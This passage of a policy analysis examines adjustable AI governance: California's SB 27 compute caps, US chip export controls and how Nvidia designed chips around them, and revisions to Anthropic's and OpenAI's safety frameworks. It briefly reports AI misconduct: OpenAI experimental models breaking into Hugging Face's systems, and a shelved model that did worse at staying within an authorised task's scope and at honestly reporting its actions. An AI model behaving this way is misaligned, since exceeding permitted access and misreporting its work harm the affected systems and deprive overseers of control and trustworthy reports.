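So California has the private assessors from Hadfield and Clark's plan, but it doesn't set the outcomes companies must meet or require companies to hire the assessors, and those two features were supposed to make the market work. McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary and flexible framework, and supporters can fairly say that the state needs competent auditors before it can require audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed even this voluntary version because California would get its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the law. While audits remain voluntary, demand for them will depend mostly on how customers, insurers and courts treat the results.

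### SB 27: a state office that adjusts the pace of AI

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would delegate far more power than the legislature refused to give the Attorney General in 2025. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit how fast the largest developers can use AI to improve AI, and the Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust the limits every quarter.

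The bill would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027, such a company could devote only a certain percentage of its compute to frontier research. It would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate that research, though it could sell the model to customers immediately. The first version of the bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. From July 2027, the state office could impose other limits on the rate of progress or require a minimum share of compute for safety work.

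A fixed cap on the share of compute a developer can spend on research would mostly cause a one-time delay. Suppose a developer spends 60% of its compute on research and the cap is 30%. Its research compute halves immediately, but if its total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to its old level after twelve months and keeps growing as fast as before. To keep slowing the developer down, the office would have to lower the cap repeatedly, which is a reason for the quarterly adjustments. The waiting period, by contrast, would matter most once AI did nearly all the research, because each generation of models would have to wait before it could help build the next.

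Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, want it to pass and think that, quite optimistically, it might gain a year or so. They also give the most detailed list of its faults. Models below 10²⁵ FLOP are exempt, so a company could do its research with smaller models once they become nearly as good as larger ones. SB 53's threshold ages in the same way. Developers could also choose how to measure their own compute, or leave research to start-ups that the limits don't cover. Companies would have to publish monthly compute reports, but independent verification would begin only in October 2028, so for 18 months the state office would adjust limits using figures that nobody outside the companies had checked.

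Others worry about too much control. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but writes that a year earlier he would have feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He also reports that an OpenAI employee liked other parts of the bill but had doubts about capping a percentage of compute. The Office of Emergency Services, best known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires, would need specialists to judge, four times a year, how quickly a few rich companies should be allowed to progress. Becker's answer, which White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, is that AI capabilities "are outpacing our ability to control it" and that competition keeps companies from slowing down on their own.

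An April start is ambitious too. California laws normally take effect the following January, so the bill would need an urgency clause, which requires two-thirds of each chamber. The new governor, Xavier Becerra, would also have to sign the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed the federal bill as written, California's office might lose its new powers before making any adjustments.

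## US chip export controls: frequent revision without a schedule

The US government can already act quickly on AI hardware, much as SB 27 would let a California office act on AI research. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips companies need a licence to export. Between October 2022 and November 2026, it changed its policy on AI chips for China about ten times, sometimes without notice. BIS has revised its chip rules ad hoc, with no set dates or indicators for doing so, whereas SB 27 would at least require a review every quarter.

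### How BIS can change a rule in a day

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. The Act exempts BIS from these steps, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) notes, and limits challenges in court. BIS often issues "interim final rules", which can take effect within days and invite comments afterwards. It can also write to a single company to require licences for particular products. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, received such a letter about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022.

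Six weeks later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the restrictions to every company. The rule took effect in stages over two weeks, with a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS would normally refuse a licence. Some firms asked for longer notice in future, and one thought BIS hadn't been ready to explain the rule. In its revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. Preventing stockpiling is a good reason to tighten a rule without warning, but not to loosen one without consultation, which BIS also did in January 2026.

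| Date | Change | Direction | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Licences for powerful chips with fast links | Tighter | Within two weeks |
| 17 October 2023 | New performance measures, more countries | Tighter | 17 November, but 23 October for Nvidia's main chips |
| 2 December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Same day to 31 December |
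| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter | Most duties due 15 May 2025, never enforced |
| 16 January 2025 | More checks on who designs the chips that factories make | Tighter | Within about two weeks |
| 9 April 2025 | Letter requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Immediately |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Immediately |
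| July to August 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | Looser | Within weeks |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Looser | Same day |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned firms abroad need licences | Disputed | Immediately |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for remote access, five more countries | Tighter | Four days after BIS announced it |

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these changes, a week before leaving office. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced caps, and China would have remained largely shut out. The rule also covered the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold California uses. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced two days before the main duties were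 due to start that it wouldn't enforce them.

BIS then left the rule in the regulations for another 18 months. Some of its provisions restated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether those still applied. One question was whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that such subsidiaries may have been able to buy the chips without licences for 18 months, but that Trump officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed.

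### How Nvidia designed around two sets of rules

Under the 2022 rule, exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip's processing performance reached 4,800, on a scale explained below, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The data-rate condition was aimed at AI training, which developers spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

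Nvidia was selling a substitute, the A800, in China about a month later. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* describes it as identical to the A100 except that its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Wayne Lam, an analyst quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, called it a repackaged A100 "designed to avoid" the restrictions. Nvidia did the same with the faster H100, and the resulting H800 had over three times the performance that the rule was meant to restrict. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s.

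The 2023 revision dropped the link test, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains, and defined two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length makes scores at different precisions comparable. The formula uses the highest of these scores. Die area is the area of the chip's logic silicon that uses modern, non-planar transistors.

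Viperatech's *NVIDIA A800 Enterprise 80GB PCIe* lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for both the A100 and the A800. That is 156 MacTOPS, so their total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits, the chips do twice as many operations per second, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia gives the A100's die area as 826 square millimetres, so that chip's performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0.

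The new rule set these limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres:

| TPP | Performance density | What an exporter to China had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notify BIS, which had 25 days to object |

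The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the computing power of restricted ones. A chip a third the size of an A100, built the same way, would have a TPP of only 1,664, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would need a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside all four rows. Nvidia published no data sheet for it that buyers could easily find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a customer who asked for one was told to try the sales team. The widely reported figure is 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is 1.3% below 2,400, the lowest limit for chips with a density under 3.2. If the H20 has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, as analysts believe, its density is about 2.9. Nvidia could lower both scores by disabling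 parts of a large die, because this reduces TPP while the unused silicon still counts towards the area.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | About 19 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | About 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

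The H20 was slow at arithmetic but could read its memory at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than calculating with them, so the H20 was good at running models. That became more important once reasoning models such as R1 began using large amounts of compute for each answer. Neither of the 2023 measures took memory speed into account, but the letter that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 did. It came about 18 months after the rule that the H20 was built to satisfy.

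### From a ban to a share of sales

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia it would grant export licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a deal with China over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed.

The next reversal concerned a much stronger chip, the H200. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it in China if the government received 25%, and the January rule put this into practice, as JD Supra describes. Lenovo Press gives the H200's 16-bit speed as 990 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. The rule set the new limits at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip named in the rule,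 has a TPP of about 20,900. BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limits just above them.

The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, and exporters to show that sales to China won't delay American orders. It also limits exports of a product to China to half the amount shipped to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the agency's announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". By then Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with more than twice the H200's TPP, had been on the market for about a year. But the 25% payment is unrelated to the chip's capability or to how a Chinese buyer might use it.

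### Three years to deal with remote access

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting computers in another country. In October 2023, BIS cited reports of Chinese firms using data centres abroad and asked cloud companies how it should respond. Its rule on remote access took effect 37 months later, on 19 November 2026.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may divert them to China. American-owned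 customers in those countries are exempt.

Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the sites count as linked, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers. Companies could therefore end up designing around a threshold again. DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train. A data centre with 757 H200s, just below the limit, could provide that many chip-hours in about five months. Current leading models need far more compute, so the limit still matters, but it doesn't prevent Chinese companies from training useful models abroad.

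Unusually, the announcement from BIS (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It doesn't explain why BIS, which has the legal authority and the technical staff, didn't write the rule. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), linked the rule to the controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Meanwhile, House Democrats were seeking records to find out whether officials had mishandled a Singapore chip-diversion investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Political pressure probably determined when the rule appeared, since the technical problem had been known for years.

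### What the controls have achieved

The direct effects on sales are the easiest to measure. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban began, couldn't ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Sales didn't recover after the government lifted the ban. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

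The evidence of stockpiling is also fairly good. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, mainly A800s, because they feared new restrictions. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking equipment, rose from 14% in 2022 to 49% in early 2024, as Dutch export limits were tightening. ASML said it was filling old Chinese orders, so stockpiling can't explain the whole increase. Rumours of a rule can also set off stockpiling, which limits how much BIS gains by keeping the formal notice short.

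Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is around a million chips if each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, which is roughly right for an H100. Figures from prosecutions are firmer but much lower. One case, made public on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, involved $160 million of chips, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

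The controls' effect on Chinese AI is harder to determine. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Supporters of the controls can argue that the gap would otherwise have closed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Opponents can point out that DeepSeek came close to the leading American models anyway, and that scarcity gave it a reason to train more efficiently. But DeepSeek used H800s bought during the year when the link test allowed their export, so its success is poor evidence about what well-designed controls would have done. The average gap can't show which side is right, because nobody has observed how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to chips since 2022.

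Chinese chip production has grown, but estimates of its size conflict. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Some analysts gave figures several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of dies made in Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made over two million of these dies for an intermediary. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks intended to help factories comply with the controls. *BIS Reverses Course*, published by Introl, which sells data-centre services, gives a very rough estimate that the H200 policy would let China buy 900,000 chips in 2026, twice what its own factories could make.

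China has heavily subsidised its chip industry since 2014, so American controls can't be the only reason for the growth. But the controls did give Chinese AI companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips they might otherwise have rejected.

### Fast correction or a loss of credibility?

Defenders of BIS can fairly say that it closed gaps that a statute would have left open much longer. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 in China for about a year before BIS restricted them. If Congress had written the 600 GB/s test into law, correcting it would have required another act, and Nvidia would have had plenty of time to lobby against that act. When BIS learned how companies were avoiding the rule, it replaced the 600 GB/s test with measures that were harder to evade.

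BIS has been slower in other cases. Nvidia got around the first rule in about a month, and BIS took a year to respond. It took longer to restrict the H20, and three years to restrict remote access. BIS had the legal power to act sooner in all of these cases. A quick procedure shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but officials still have to decide to act.

The case against BIS is that companies and foreign governments can't tell what the policy will be next year, or even what it is for. The H20 went from legal to banned to licensed for a fee within about five months. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. In November, after a trade truce with China, it suspended the change for a year. If officials are willing to trade away a security rule, China has a reason to offer concessions to get it removed, and allies have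 less reason to accept the cost of matching it. Unpredictability also gives Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic chips even when American ones are legal. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the H200.

Sudden changes also hurt businesses outside China. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled in about the first two weeks after the November 2026 rule. Some of that was intended, since the rule stops Chinese customers from renting restricted chips, and some deals may resume once operators get licences. But a company that signed a ten-year lease on a data centre in Malaysia under the old rules could not have planned for the new ones.

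On balance, the criticism is more convincing for the changes since April 2025 than for earlier ones. The first two rules had the same aim, and the second fixed an obvious fault in the first. The later reversals mixed security goals with trade and revenue goals, and they loosened the limits far more than any flaw in those limits could justify.

BIS could keep its power to revise the rules quickly and still be more predictable. Chip performance is much easier to measure than the abilities of an AI model, so BIS could publish a formula for the limit, such as 30% of the TPP of the best American chip on sale, and recalculate the limit every year. Companies would know roughly what they could sell, and officials would have to explain any departure from the formula. But the limit would rise as American chips improved, even if older chips were still powerful enough to train dangerous models. BIS would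 need a separate limit for that danger, and to set it, BIS would have to decide how much computing power is too much for China, however far ahead the United States is.

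## Company safety frameworks: commitments tied to capability thresholds

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have tried to decide in advance, at least in part, how much capability is too much in their own models. They publish safety frameworks built on if-then commitments, which say that if a model has a stated dangerous capability, the company will apply stated safeguards or stop until it can. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, eleven other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California now requires large developers to have such a framework.

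### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic in 2025. In between, he worked through an example in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The danger he chose was an AI model that could replace a human expert in advising someone on building a chemical or biological weapon. His commitment has four steps:

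1. **Name the capability.** The model can give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. **Test for it.** The company checks whether each new model is close to having that capability.
3. **Apply safeguards.** Even a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to steal its weights.
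4. **Otherwise, stop.** A company that can't provide those safeguards doesn't release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models got close.

Testing is the hardest step. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would compare how many novices could build a weapon using the model with how many could using only textbooks and a search engine. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but such studies are slow and expensive, so companies rely mostly on quick sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions almost certainly can't do the real task, but one that passes may still be far from dangerous, so the company can no longer show whether it is safe.

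The 2024 frameworks differed in how firmly they tied safeguards to capabilities. OpenAI graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical. Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", named after the safety levels of biological laboratories, and promised to pause if it couldn't meet the level a model required. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but chose the safeguards case by case.

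Karnofsky warned that many of these tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived after another year or two. He also didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thought governments would eventually have to enforce the commitments.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times. The table draws mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

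| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, written reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three, no fixed safety margin, no tests chosen in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping states with modest resources to build weapons | Promise to define tests for the next safety level ahead of time |
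| 2.2, May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, public safety roadmap, new category for sabotage by AI | Commitment to pause, promise of stronger security at higher levels, nuclear and radiological risks |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | More power for the company's trust over outside reviews, notice of cuts in published reports | Uncut risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of nearly all staff |

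(The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of its board.)

The 2024 changes look mostly like learning. The original policy required a sixfold safety margin in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and new tests after each fourfold increase, so even the largest model trained between tests should have been a factor of 1.5 short of the danger level. But Anthropic found it couldn't predict such margins with any confidence. It also finished one round of tests three days late and concluded that quarterly deadlines were leading its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Anthropic (2026) lists these shortfalls on its page of policy updates and admits there that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

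The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it first had to apply that standard to a model. It reasoned that weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic had a strong reason to find the argument convincing because it was about to be held to the standard.

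The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, the lower of two thresholds was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year.

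Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of AI progress doubles and the doubling plausibly comes largely from automation. For example, if compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined gain is 9 times, and doubling the rate of progress would raise it to 9², or 81 times. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI, because the company wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. But a threshold so close to runaway self-improvement leaves little time to prepare for it.

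Some revisions are hard to classify as tighter or looser. In version 3.0, a model reached the higher biological threshold if it could "significantly help" expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model must be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder to meet, but the weapon now only has to be as harmful as COVID-19.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

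Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic now promises to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It presents most of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

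Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which it couldn't show whether they were safe or dangerous, so crossing a threshold hadn't persuaded anyone else to act. Second, the US government had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for later levels. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

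Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, perhaps of years, or a comparable slowdown. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he expects its risk reports to be more honest now that it can answer frankly without being forced to stop.

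The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened this exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. Since the 2026 change, they say, it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

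Impossibility is the weakest of the three reasons. RAND research that Anthropic cites found that the highest level of security, against top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible", but Anthropic also moved the level below that into its recommendations. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic could perhaps have met its requirements by pausing, which is what the old policy promised in that situation. The argument about rivals is stronger because it depends only on a pause doing more harm than good, not on any safeguard being impossible. However, Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023.

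### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI put a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

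These conditions are better than an unrestricted exception, but they still allow a company to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60%, which is still more protective than the rival, if it judged that most people seeking such help would use the rival's model anyway. If several companies reasoned this way, the least careful of them would largely determine how careful the others were.

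Anthropic's clauses work in the opposite direction. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their standard, again delaying if necessary. It will also make "a significant effort" to copy a rival's better safeguard when the cost is similar, but it will not necessarily delay development to do so.

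It is hard to see when the two promises to delay would apply, because companies keep their most advanced models secret and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic can rarely know the state of its competitors' safeguards. He thinks the promises mainly signal the company's intentions.

### Decisions that frameworks have changed

Anthropic's activation of its "ASL-3" protections in May 2025 is the best evidence that a framework can change what a company does. The company could no longer make a good case that Claude Opus 4 wouldn't help novices build biological weapons, so as a precaution it added classifiers, which are separate AI programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make model weights harder to steal.

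Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have made its models so resistant to misuse without the policy, because the work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He is less sure that the work was worth the effort. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He also worries that the focus on theft of model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security.

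OpenAI's framework affected a model before release. In August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest grade in the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out the danger.

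An earlier, separate pause followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's experimental models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once it had met new safety and security requirements. Seetharaman reported that Astra wasn't involved in the break-in. This looks more like ad hoc revision than an if-then commitment, since OpenAI raised its requirements after the harm.

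OpenAI then required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model does what its developers and users intend, before it could be used widely inside the company. OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which concerned staying within the scope of an authorised task and reporting what it had done.

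OpenAI made a real sacrifice by shelving a model so close to its launch, and few outsiders would have known to demand it. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the company gave up an upgrade for a month or two. No company has yet faced the much harder test of stopping work on a whole generation of models while rivals continue.

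### Learning or erosion?

Companies defend their revisions by saying that the early thresholds were guesses. Karnofsky always regarded Anthropic's first policy as a draft, and said in 2026 that he would have argued for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would treat it as binding. He had already argued in December 2024, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024), that companies might reduce risk fastest by releasing their safety practices early and improving them through use.

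Critics reply that the commitments failed just as they were becoming burdensome. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision and accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. Over 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

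*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests holding companies to what people would have promised a few years earlier. The essay argues that in 2020 people would have called for a pause once AI showed deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' goals, and that models have now done or nearly done these things. This is a useful check on standards that slip gradually, but it does not account for anything learned since 2020, and anyone can invent a strict promise that nobody made. The 2023 and 2024 policies are better evidence because companies published them.

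By that comparison, Anthropic's record is mixed. It relaxed its rules on testing deadlines and safety margins after missing a deadline and failing to produce reliable margins, so those changes drew on experience. But it dropped its commitment to pause before it ever had to pause, because of the downsides it expected. Since May 2025, it has mostly loosened rules about what it must do and added disclosure requirements. Williams and Freund still prefer the new policy on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra disclosure.

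Publishing reasons in advance would make the two easier to tell apart. Anthropic must publish a revised policy, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but doesn't have to give advance notice. Karnofsky began pushing for the 2026 rewrite a year before outsiders saw it. A 90-day notice period would have let outsiders question the reasoning while the old rules still applied. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimates, they would grow about 1.6-fold in 90 days. That delay seems tolerable when a rule is being relaxed. A company could still tighten its rules immediately.

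Notice doesn't stop a company that is determined to go ahead, so some people also want outside approval. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and must consult the trust, which has no separate veto. Outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops in the company (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). They can publish what they find, but that doesn't let them block a decision.

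Finding suitable outsiders is also difficult, because they need expert knowledge and access to secrets but must not depend on the company's goodwill. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and may become major donors to them. A government regulator would have fewer such ties, and OpenAI now wants Congress to impose mandatory requirements. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that AI laboratories "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks.

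Companies could also make their commitments harder to loosen than to tighten, much as the EU's AI Act sets an extra condition for removing a high-risk use from its list. For example, a company could require each new model to do at least as well as the last one on tests of honesty and obedience to limits, and let only an outside body grant exceptions. The standard would rise as models improved, though one lucky score could set it too high. The main objection is that companies would promise less, because a developer that can hardly ever relax a rule has good reason to write a weak one. Karnofsky says he would have done roughly that in 2023. Rules that are hard to loosen therefore suit safeguards that companies already have in place, since they know how burdensome those are. For models that don't exist yet, companies would probably make more ambitious promises if they could relax them after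 public notice and outside approval.

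## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: oversight that loosens in stages

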